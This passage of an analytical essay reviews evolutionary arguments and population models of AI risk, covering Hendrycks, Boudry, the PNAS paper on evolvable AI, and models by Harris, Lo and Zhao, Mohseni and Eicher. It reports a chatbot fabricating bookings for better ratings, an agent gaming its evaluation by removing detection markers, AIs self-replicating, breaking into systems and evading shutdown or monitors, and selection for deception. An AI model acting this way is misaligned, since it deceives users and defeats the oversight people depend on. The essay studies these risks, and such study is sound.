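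Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that this reply does not show that domesticated AI would be safe. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, for example, and an army that keeps the deadliest version of a weapon has domesticated it, because the army completely controls its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also argue that even under competition, what spreads depends on what customers and regulators demand, and they cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that grew safer.

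Boudry and Friederich are less convincing when they say that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". The breeders of the Dekalb hens wanted eggs, but they also got birds that did badly in shared cages. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeding can go wrong, citing potato varieties that turned poisonous. But they see no reason why human selectors would favour selfishness by accident. Judging animals one at a time, as the hens' breeders did, is one such reason.

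Another objection is that an intelligent system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its aims only if it already had selfish ones, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. For selection to produce the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and correcting it. This answer covers selfishness that selection builds up from nothing, but it is less reassuring if training produces a selfish motive in some other way, because developers who select by behaviour could then keep the system that hides the motive best.

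Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection could well produce agents that resist being switched off. Such *feral AI* would also need a source of variation, since selection can't favor some copies over others if they are all identical. An intelligent system might plan its successors instead of leaving them to chance, which they would not count as blind evolution. However, even if each system planned its successors, no one would be in charge of the whole population. Similarly, managers plan, but markets still eliminate some of their firms for reasons none of them foresaw.

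### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, takes a position between these two. It defines *evolvable AI* as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels. Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major transitions, the events in which evolution itself began to work in a new way. There have been only seven or eight in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

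Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the *breeder* scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In the *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment where no one sets a standard. They think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also reports this point. Viruses show that something can evolve ways around our defences without thinking.

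Both scenarios already exist on computers. Since the 1960s, programmers have bred solutions to hard problems by varying candidates and keeping the best. Tierra is at the other extreme. It is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then other parasites that exploited them, but all of them stayed inside the simulation.

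The disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, tests that version and keeps it if the new agent does something useful. The agents also get better at rewriting themselves. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's online response to their paper, points out that an agent's chance of having descendants depends mostly on two coding tests that people chose. On that description, Boudry is right to call the process breeding. It would come closer to an ecosystem if the agents could choose their own tests or find their own computers to run on.

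### Why breeders might lose control

Müller and colleagues give three main reasons for thinking that domestication may not last. The first is that AI developers select for intelligence, the same advantage that lets people control their animals. Breeding cows for milk, by contrast, does not make them harder to control.

Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board. An agent that writes code and uses other people's computers gets better at its work partly by learning how those computers operate, and that knowledge would also help it get around restrictions. This correlated response in ability doesn't imply that the agent will want to escape, so Boudry's distinction between capacity and motive holds here.

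The second reason is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. A company may select for docility, but then a platform may select the version that holds users' attention, and a criminal may select the one that evades filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers, often without a plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. Varied demands should also make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He compares harmful versions to cigarettes, which companies made addictive for profit.

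The cigarette comparison is a significant concession, because it shows that people can select for a trait without intending to. Smokers who pick the more satisfying brand may be favoring the more addictive one, and users who return to the most flattering chatbot are favoring flattery. Darwin called this unconscious selection. It fits poorly into Boudry's two categories, breeding and blind selection, yet it probably accounts for much of the selection on today's AI systems.

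The third reason is that incomplete controls on AI systems that have already begun to copy themselves would favour copies that evade those controls, just as widespread use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Suppose each sweep by defenders deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. The ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows fiftyfold with each sweep. If it starts at one to 10,000, evasive copies outnumber ordinary ones by more than twelve to one after three sweeps.

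Early action makes a large difference in this example. If one copy in 10,000 is evasive, a population of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing any, while a population of 100,000 will almost certainly contain several. Boudry accepts the argument about resistance, and also thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

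The speed of such evolution worries Steels most. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in its account of the paper that organisms have to wait for useful mutations, whereas evolvable AI could improve itself by design and pass on what it had learned. Müller and colleagues want regulators to control replication and heredity and to change what selection favours. Above all, they want humans to keep central control over how AI systems reproduce, and they say this control must be "absolute and complete".

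That last demand would be hard to meet, because people have already downloaded open-weight models in huge numbers and nobody can recall the copies. A narrower rule against releasing agents that replicate on their own would still let people copy models in the ordinary way, but regulators would have to decide which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem is useful but that regulators can't act on it until they can measure it. In addition to the usual checks for capability, bias and deception, they propose assessing whether the whole system around a model has become able to evolve. A model with no memory might pass such an assessment on its own but fail once someone connects it to tools that let it rewrite its instructions and start new copies.

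### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a shorter version of his objections as a letter in PNAS. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought the paper exaggerated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry answered them online in *What Does AI Want?*

They first disagree about how much a breeder can learn from behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by what they do, because nobody will understand their inner workings well enough, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing any genetics.

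Breeders succeeded with dogs, but one dangerous dog can hurt only a few people. Suppose an AI system fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. It has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, but if customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times daily. An AI system may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which dogs don't do. Selection on behaviour can still work for AI, but developers need far more evidence than breeders do before they deploy many copies of a system.

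The second dispute is about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives an AI system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry objects to the word "deception" because in biology a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings are misleading, but the genes for those markings become more common when the deception works. Boudry argues that a language model gains nothing comparable after release, since its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, it produces lies because its training text contains them, which is also why it can produce declarations of love.

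Language models get some of the feedback that Boudry says is missing. The chatbot trained on users' ratings learned to report bookings it had never made, and its lies became more frequent because they earned good ratings. This feedback worked through learning rather than through competition between copies.

He also argues that deception lowers an AI system's fitness, since developers retrain models that deceive. But this holds only for deception that developers detect, and filtering out the booking chatbot's lies led it to a subtler kind of manipulation. None of this shows that a chatbot cares about its own survival, but Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that, because a false statement can give a system access to money or computers whatever its cause.

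Boudry argues more broadly that people use "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while a program has a narrow target and does nothing until someone prompts it. This describes a chatbot better than an agent that works for hours after a single instruction. But long tasks alone don't show that an agent has acquired a drive to survive, because it can do them without having any other aim.

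Müller and colleagues cite experiments as evidence of how near the danger is. In these experiments, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make the ecosystem scenario possible. The 2026 incidents in which models entered real outside systems during tests are also evidence about whether people can contain capable systems, not about whether selection has made those systems selfish.

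Boudry cites computer viruses as a precedent. Defenders have held them off for decades without a true catastrophe, even though some viruses change their own code to escape detection. He expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which obedient AI systems would hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The precedent gives some reassurance about defenders but less about evolution, because people write most computer viruses, and the viruses can't invent a new method of attack when an old one fails. An AI system that could do so would be a harder opponent. Boudry himself raises a discouraging case, the large mammals our ancestors hunted to extinction, but answers that feral AIs would face intelligent rivals, which those hunters did not.

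A reader of Boudry's first response pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves and keep much of the friendliness people bred into their ancestors. An escaped AI system would similarly start with the habits its developers had trained into it. How long it kept them would depend on whether they reduced how many of its copies survived.

The last dispute is about precaution. Müller and colleagues quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that forgoing a technology can do harm too. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and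 the suspension of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused.

Planning for the worst expert opinion would be a poor general rule, because some expert fears disaster from almost any important technology. This problem matters less here because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and such a ban would give up few of AI's benefits, since companies can sell useful agents that do not copy themselves. The remaining dispute is mostly about how urgent the ban is and how much else regulators should restrict.

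### Danger without selfishness

The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, in a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, hold that selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among the writers who warn that AI may evolve in uncontrolled ways, so their position does not imply that such AI is safe. The token market supports their view, since useless answers like those its agents gave could be disastrous in a hospital or a bank even without a selfish motive. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are also dangerous without any motive. If Ramsey and Tao are right, looking for selfish motives in AI systems will miss part of the danger, and regulators should also examine what makes systems spread.

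Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether there is a whole agent that selection could make selfish. In an essay on AI and evolution that Boudry quotes, Drexler says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He adds that one AI product may consist of dozens of models, each started for a brief task and then shut down, with no lasting entity connecting them.

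This makes an AI seem less like a single creature struggling to survive, but it does not rule out selection. Animals die, but the genes they carry persist through copies. A model or prompt that developers reuse in many products can spread in the same way, even if each product runs for only a few seconds. It may spread for ordinary reasons, such as low cost or compatibility with popular software. Drexler's point is also limited as a forecast, since developers can build agents with long memories and lasting identities if customers want them.

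In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI may come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on the combination. The complex cells of plants and animals arose when two simpler microbes merged in this way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists growing dependence on AI and feedback between people and AI systems as early signs of such a change. Hochberg told heise online that the change need not be threatening, though in earlier transitions the members often lost their autonomy as more stable forms of organisation, such as insect societies, emerged.

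Selection can act on such combinations only if they differ, succeed or fail as units, and produce new combinations that resemble them. Mitochondria, the descendants of one of those ancient microbes, pass from a mother to her offspring inside the egg. People do not inherit AI systems from their parents in this way. Companies that have built their work around a particular AI system come closer to meeting these conditions if new companies copy the whole arrangement. Selection might then discourage AI systems from harming the people they work with, because they would succeed or fail together. It would not protect people's independence, because a company could outcompete its rivals by leaving its staff fewer decisions to make.

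### Which premises depend on control of copying

Hendrycks's first premise holds no matter who controls copying, because AI systems and their components vary, pass on traits and spread at different rates. But the premise implies little, since it applies equally to sheepdogs and shops.

His second premise is partly right. AI developers compete intensely, but that does not guarantee strong selection among their products. Manufacturing firms also compete hard, yet the more productive ones gained little ground on the rest. Selection was much stronger in the simulated arithmetic markets, where copying was fast and accurate. Selection among AI systems could therefore strengthen as copying gets faster and cheaper, even if competition between companies stays the same.

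The third premise depends most on who controls copying. Suppose that a tendency to evade shutdown makes a system 10 per cent better at copying itself but makes people 20 per cent less willing to copy it. If systems do a share *f* of all the copying without permission, the tendency changes fitness by

0.1f − 0.2(1 − f)

The trait spreads only if *f* is more than two thirds. While people do most of the copying and can recognise the trait, it should become rarer. If they can't recognise it, the 20 per cent penalty disappears and the trait spreads at any value of *f* above zero.

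The calculation also assumes a single mixed population. If a few systems copied themselves on computers that nobody was watching, *f* would be 1 for that group, and evasion would spread within it whatever customers elsewhere preferred. So even if nearly all AI systems were domesticated, a small feral population could still evolve in the direction Hendrycks fears.

His conclusion also requires feral systems to become the *most influential* ones, and they might not. They would have to steal computing power, earn it or persuade someone to provide it, while domesticated systems ran in data centres that companies had built for them. A feral population could still do serious damage, as computer viruses do. To dominate, it would have to outgrow systems with far more resources, or the people running those systems would have to hand over control of copying.

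## Mathematical models of AI populations

Hendrycks used little mathematics to argue that selection favours selfish AI. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one. Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to reflect that people can pay AIs by results, as they pay employees, and may stop investing in AIs that do no work.

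Several researchers published models of AI populations in 2026. The models differ mainly in who designs new systems and what people can reward.

### AIs that design their successors

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris published a model in which AIs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each design gets. The possible designs form a tree, so no line of descent returns to an earlier design. Each program proposes its successors with fixed probabilities that people do not control. A program's fitness is the computing power that people give its successors.

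Fitness does not have to rise in this model. The tree might be a single line in which each program designs a slightly worse successor, so people would have no better design to fund. In the Price equation, the selection term would then be zero, because programs within a generation do not vary, and the transmission term would be negative.

A program's immediate fitness is also a poor guide to its long-run success. Harris therefore defines the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. If f̄ₖ is the average fitness of the descendants after k generations, the exponent is the limit of

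(f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₙ₋₁)^(1/n)

as n grows. Suppose program A gets enough computing power for three successors, but all its later descendants get enough for only one each. Program B gets enough for one successor, and its later descendants get enough for two each. After ten generations A has 3 descendants and B has 512. Their exponents are 1 and 2, so A's share of the population falls towards zero.

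Harris adds a condition, *η-locking*, to guarantee that fitness rises. Every program must have at least a fixed chance η (eta) of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and each new design is half as fit as its parent. The table shows average fitness with no locked copies and with η at 10 per cent.

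| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked copies | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 10% locked copies | 2 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 1.92 |

With locking, average fitness falls at first because most successors are new and worse designs. It recovers as locked copies of the first program multiply, and by the fifth generation they make up 93 per cent of the population. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and η-locking holds, average fitness approaches the highest level the tree allows. Locked copies also come to make up almost the whole population, so almost all new programs are eventually copies rather than new designs.

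If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly. High average fitness does not rule out disaster, because a single badly misaligned program might cause one while almost all the others work well.

### Selection for deception

Harris then models fitness as the sum of two parts, one from capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. He assumes capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both.

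Suppose an AI can gain up to 10 successors through capability and up to 2 more through deception. If honest and deceptive AIs of the highest capability start in equal numbers, the deceptive ones outnumber the honest ones by 38 to 1 after 20 generations. This assumes that deception does not reduce capability. If an AI lost two successors through reduced capability for every one it gained through deception, the fittest AI would be honest.

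Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than by human judgement. Deceiving a human evaluator would then bring no advantage. But an AI could still score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Harris accepts that his remedy would not prevent this.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) model agents that generate variants of themselves and keep whichever one an evaluator prefers. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agents approach it as fast as they would approach the right one, and generating more variants gets them there sooner. Lo and Zhao cite an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites coding agents, in which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used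 to detect invented tool use.

Competition outside the test can eventually correct the error, but may take a long time. A lineage that behaves correctly and grows 2 per cent faster per generation than a rival 10,000 times its size needs about 465 generations to catch up. In the paper's main numerical example, agents that make ten variants per generation almost reach their target in about four generations.

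### Helping people as insurance

In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AIs that help people. All the copies in an AI lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can disable them all. People then choose which copies to restore. Lo and Zhao call a copy *aligned* if it gives up some growth to serve people, and *self-directed* if it uses all its resources to multiply. Lineages differ in their inherited *aligned share*, the fraction of copies that are aligned.

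The following numbers are illustrative. They give the descendants that each copy leaves.

| | Normal period (probability 0.8) | Shared failure (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed copy | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Aligned copy | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |

Self-directed copies leave more descendants on average, but a lineage made up only of them dies out at the first failure. Its chance of lasting ten periods is about 11 per cent. A lineage with aligned share f multiplies by 3 − f in a normal period and by f in a failure. Growth compounds, so the long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

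0.8 ln(3 − f) + 0.2 ln f

This is highest when 0.2/f = 0.8/(3 − f), which gives f = 0.6. Over ten periods with two failures, a lineage with this share of aligned copies grows 396-fold, a fully aligned lineage grows 256-fold, and a fully self-directed one dies out. Like insurance, aligned copies reduce growth in good periods but prevent extinction in bad ones.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a starker case, in which the environment rewards one action in 80 per cent of generations and another in the rest, and only copies that took the rewarded action multiply. A copy that always takes the first action succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while one that mixes the two in the same 80:20 proportion succeeds only 68 per cent. But the mixed lineage grows fastest, because any lineage that sticks to one action eventually dies out. Brennan and colleagues add that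 such selection makes AI behave well only to the extent that the environment rewards good conduct.

Aligned copies gain an advantage from making people richer only if people then favour the copies that helped them. If people instead restored every lineage equally, all the lineages would benefit, but only the aligned copies would have given something up.

People can also reward aligned copies in normal periods. In the example, if people gave each aligned copy enough resources for one more descendant and gave self-directed copies nothing, selection would favour full alignment. This supports Cowen's first point, provided that people reward real help and not just whatever pleases them. The model does not cover the contracts he asked for, because its copies inherit their behaviour and cannot respond to an offer of payment.

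### How the insurance stops paying

Aligned copies are worth less as insurance if self-directed copies also recover from failures. Let y be the number of descendants that a self-directed copy leaves after a failure for each one that an aligned copy leaves. For the example, the best aligned share is then

f = 0.6 − 0.8y/(1 − y)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The last two columns show two ways in which each value of y can arise. Targeting accuracy is the chance that people restore an aligned copy, and also the chance that they refuse to restore a self-directed one.

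| y | Best aligned share | Targeting accuracy, if AIs cannot restore themselves | AIs' own restoring capacity as a share of people's, if targeting is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 1/5 | 40% | 83% | 25% |
| 1/3 | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| 3/7 | 0% | 70% | 75% |

At 3/7 or above, the best aligned share is zero. People may still restore some copies, but they no longer favour aligned copies enough to offset those copies' slower growth. People can also favour a trait other than helpfulness, such as the conversational style that contributed to GPT-4o's reprieve.

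Lineages can reduce their dependence on people by investing in their own backups. In the example, an aligned copy gives up one descendant in a normal period to gain one after a failure. If giving up one descendant for backups would save more than one after a failure, selection favours backups instead, and the best share of aligned copies drops straight to zero.

Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can supply 1,000 restorations after a failure, however many copies there are, and each copy can produce 0.3 descendants without help. With perfect targeting, the highest achievable share of aligned copies is 36 per cent in a population of 1,000 and zero in a population of 2,500.

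People may also stop checking which copies deserve help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, people who skip it do better. Lo and Zhao show that checking then dies out. If those who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. The model treats checking as a trait that people inherit. In practice, companies and governments would do much of the checking and can spread the cost through fees or taxes, so this seems the easiest of the failures to prevent.

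Lo and Zhao also assume that copies in the same lineage act independently. If all of them made the same choice in each period, the lineage could not spread its risk, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the example, full alignment would then win only if y were below about 0.2, whereas with independent copies some alignment survives up to y = 3/7. Copies of one model may well behave alike, so the independence assumption could matter a great deal.

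### Emergence, persistence and survival

The aligned share in the example answers only the first of three questions that Lo and Zhao separate:

- **Emergence:** does selection favour any alignment?
- **Persistence:** do the conditions that favour alignment last?
- **Survival:** is there enough alignment for people to survive?

At first, people can favour alignment directly by restricting the AIs they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao give an example where helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, faking help reduces it by 15 per cent, escaping control reduces it by 20 per cent, and evaluators are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Genuine help is the fittest behaviour only if the restriction reduces an AI's growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker restriction does not deter self-directed AIs, while a stronger one harms honest AIs so much when evaluators misjudge them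 that faking help becomes fitter.

Alignment can also fade after controls end. Suppose people no longer favour aligned copies, and helping still reduces those copies' growth by 5 per cent in each AI generation. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies would be about 8 per cent of its starting value. Lo and Zhao take an AI generation to last between three months and a year, so this could happen within one human lifetime.

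Survival depends on how much aligned copies help people and self-directed ones harm them. If AI's influence grows without limit as AI becomes more common, human numbers keep growing only if the aligned share exceeds

harm / (harm + benefit)

If a self-directed copy does as much harm as an aligned copy does good, the aligned share required for people to survive is 50 per cent. In the table, AIs with a quarter of people's restoring capacity have a best aligned share of 40 per cent, so selection would favour some alignment among them, but not enough. This assumes that the AIs can outgrow people without human help. AIs that cannot restore themselves at all would decline as people became too few to restore them, so they could not drive people extinct.

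Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters in which AIs depended entirely on people for restoration and got no rewards in normal periods. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough for people to survive in 2.4 per cent. Adding a reward of 20 per cent of normal growth for copies that people chose to support raised the second figure to 36 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not real-world probabilities. Still, the comparison suggests that people should reward helpful AI routinely rather than rely on repairs after rare disasters.

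Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, is more pessimistic about whether alignment will persist. Mohseni defines an AI as aligned to the degree that it cares about people's welfare. Aligned variants leave people some resources, misaligned ones keep everything, and variants grow in proportion to what they keep. The model has no shared failures, so alignment offers no insurance. Misaligned variants spread whenever their expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that aligned variants leave to people.

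Suppose aligned variants leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 per cent of their resources. The expected penalty for misaligned variants is 15 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch a smaller share of misaligned variants as those variants become more common. In this example, misaligned variants take over once they exceed a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

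The assumption that AIs grow by keeping more for themselves may not hold while people decide which AIs to use. A company may attract more customers if its AI leaves them more of the gains, as Cowen's first point suggests. The assumption would fit better if AIs could expand without customers.

### Tests that let harmful beliefs through

In the models so far, AIs have only a few kinds of behaviour. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each simulated AI a set of "beliefs", pieces of information that affect what it does. Each belief has a test score, which Eicher calls its alignment signal, and a true value, its real effect on the world. A belief is *deceptive* if it scores well but does harm. Test questions activate some of an AI's beliefs, and AIs with higher average scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit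 their beliefs, sometimes with random replacements.

The results depended mostly on how closely test scores tracked true value. The share of final beliefs that were deceptive fell from 35 per cent with no correlation between the two to zero with a perfect correlation. Average test scores hardly changed between these extremes, so an evaluator who had only the scores could not have told a good population from a harmful one. Stronger selection mainly made populations settle faster.

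In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, 32 per cent of the final ones were deceptive. The true increase is probably smaller, because the final count includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from all three clusters. Under the strongest selection, random replacements raised average test scores from 0.70 to 0.96, but the AIs' true value did not improve.

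Eicher then compared several evaluation practices with a fixed test, using about 50 runs for each:

- Covering more of the possible beliefs made no significant difference to test scores.
- Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060.
- Gradually improving evaluators' ability to recognise true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. True value rose, though not quite significantly.
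- Combining new questions, better evaluators and random replacements cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while test scores stayed level.

The combination worked best, but Eicher did not test its three parts in pairs, so it is unclear whether all of them are necessary. Eicher also models better evaluators simply by raising the correlation between scores and true value, so the simulation shows that better evaluators would help but not how to get them.

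### What to measure

Researchers could check many of the assumptions behind these results against real AI systems.

| Model | Assumption behind the result | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | Good designs persist as unchanged copies | The share of computing power that developers give to older versions |
| Harris | Deception attracts resources and costs no capability | Whether evaluators fund the same work more generously when it comes with false claims, and whether deceptive AIs design weaker successors |
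| Lo and Zhao | Failures disable whole lineages, and people restore helpful copies first | How often all copies of a model fail together, and which models companies bring back |
| Lo and Zhao | AIs need people in order to recover | The human labour needed to restore a failed system |
| Lo and Zhao | Copies act independently | How often copies of one model make the same choice in the same situation |
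| Mohseni | Variants that keep more resources spread faster | Whether AIs that leave users more of the gains win or lose market share |
| Eicher | Test scores track real effects only partly | The correlation between scores before release and benefits or harms afterwards |

Whether copies choose independently is probably the easiest to check, since anyone with access to a model can give many copies the same choice. How often shared failures occur is much harder to check. Lo and Zhao define a shared failure as an event in which every copy is lost unless someone restores it, and they know of no record of such events. Ordinary outages would not count if companies can restart all the copies from stored files.

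An experiment like the simulated arithmetic market could test the insurance result on a small scale. Each lineage's prompt would tell its agents to work carefully on a certain share of problems. The program would sometimes disable a whole lineage and restore its careful agents first. If Lo and Zhao are right, the lineages that come to dominate should work carefully on close to the share of problems that the formula predicts, and that share should fall as the program restores more of the careless agents.

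## Competition between developers and states, and the long-term future

In most models of AI populations, people decide which systems get computing power or which to restore after a failure. The companies and governments that make those decisions also compete with one another. A company that tests a model for six months may lose customers to one that tests for a month, and a government that restricts military AI may fear a neighbour that doesn't.

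### The multi-actor trap

The essayist Scott Alexander described the general pattern in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Rivals compete for something, such as sales or territory, and one of them finds it can get more by giving up something else they all value. The others must give it up too or lose their place. Suppose three AI companies each have a third of the market and test new models for six months. One cuts its testing to a month and gains customers until the other two do the same. Each company then has a third of the market again, but every model gets five months less testing.

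Selection can reduce safety testing if careful companies close and hasty ones remain. But testing can also decline without any company failing, if managers expect to lose to hasty competitors and cut it first. Real markets remove inefficient firms slowly, but that won't protect a safety practice if every manager expects to lose by keeping it.

Alexander named four things that slow such races. Competitors with spare resources can keep what they value. Some sacrifices stop helping the competitor who makes them, as when exhausted workers produce less. Companies need customers and politicians need votes, so competition often rewards giving people what they want. Laws and agreements can stop everyone from making a sacrifice. He feared that technology would weaken the first three. For example, a company that replaces its staff with robots no longer has to offer good conditions to attract workers.

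The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a more limited claim in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Scholars of technology mostly reject the idea that technology follows its own path whatever people want, but Dafoe argued that military and economic competition can force societies onto such a path. Societies that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose to those that adopt it, or end up copying them. This requires strong competition and a technology that gives a real advantage. It also depends on scale, since competition may leave few options across continents and centuries but many for one country over a decade.

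Japan's history shows how much the strength of competition matters. In the seventeenth century its rulers unified the country and restricted gun-making, and for two centuries no foreign power took advantage. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its forces with Western weapons within a few decades.

Conquest has since become a weaker form of selection. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that had existed at some time since 1816 and found that 66 of them had died, but almost none died violently after 1945. Governments racing to build military AI today are probably responding more to fear and economic rivalry than to any record of careful states disappearing.

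### A model of a development race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model to find out when careless development spreads. Two teams race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize, which represents supremacy in some area of AI. Unsafe teams skip precautions, so they save money and work faster, but they risk a setback that costs them everything they have earned. In a population of 100 players, players tend to copy those who earn more. They choose among three strategies:

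- always safe
- always unsafe
- conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then doing whatever the rival did in the previous round

In one of the paper's settings, the prize is 10,000, safe teams need 100 rounds to reach it, and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast. Two safe teams share the prize and earn 50 each per round. An unsafe team racing a safe one finishes sooner and earns 150 per round, but only if it avoids a setback. The table gives average earnings per round at three levels of risk, excluding the small income from products along the way.

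| Chance of a setback | Safe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

When the risk is 20 per cent, unsafe teams earn more whatever their rivals do, and two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so forcing teams to be safe would lower their average earnings. At 60 per cent, each team still does better by being unsafe, but two unsafe teams earn 30 each, less than two safe teams would. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the shops with loudspeakers, and regulation would help. At 90 per cent, safe behaviour tends to spread without regulation.

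Let p be the chance of a setback and s the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. Safe teams do better collectively if p > 1 − 1/s, and safe behaviour tends to spread if p > 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, the dilemma arises when p is between 33 and 78 per cent, because safe teams do better collectively but safe behaviour does not tend to spread. At the upper limit, safe and unsafe teams would earn the same on average if half of their rivals were safe.

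In the part of that range above 67 per cent, a single unsafe team among safe rivals would earn less than 50, so an industry that had become safe would tend to stay safe. Below 67 per cent, the unsafe team would earn more than 50, so a regulator would have to enforce the rule permanently. At 60 per cent, an expected fine of more than 20 per round would make safe teams earn more than unsafe ones in a population split evenly between them. The monitoring in the model is far weaker, because a team caught being unsafe loses only that round's product income, at most 4.

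The conditional strategy doesn't help in a short race either. By the time a conditionally safe team retaliates, its rival is a round ahead, which in the model is enough to win the prize. Retaliation and monitoring work better in a long race, where income along the way is worth more than a distant prize. Teams may then be more careful than is best for the group, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk can raise welfare. Adding teams to a short race enlarges the dilemma, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

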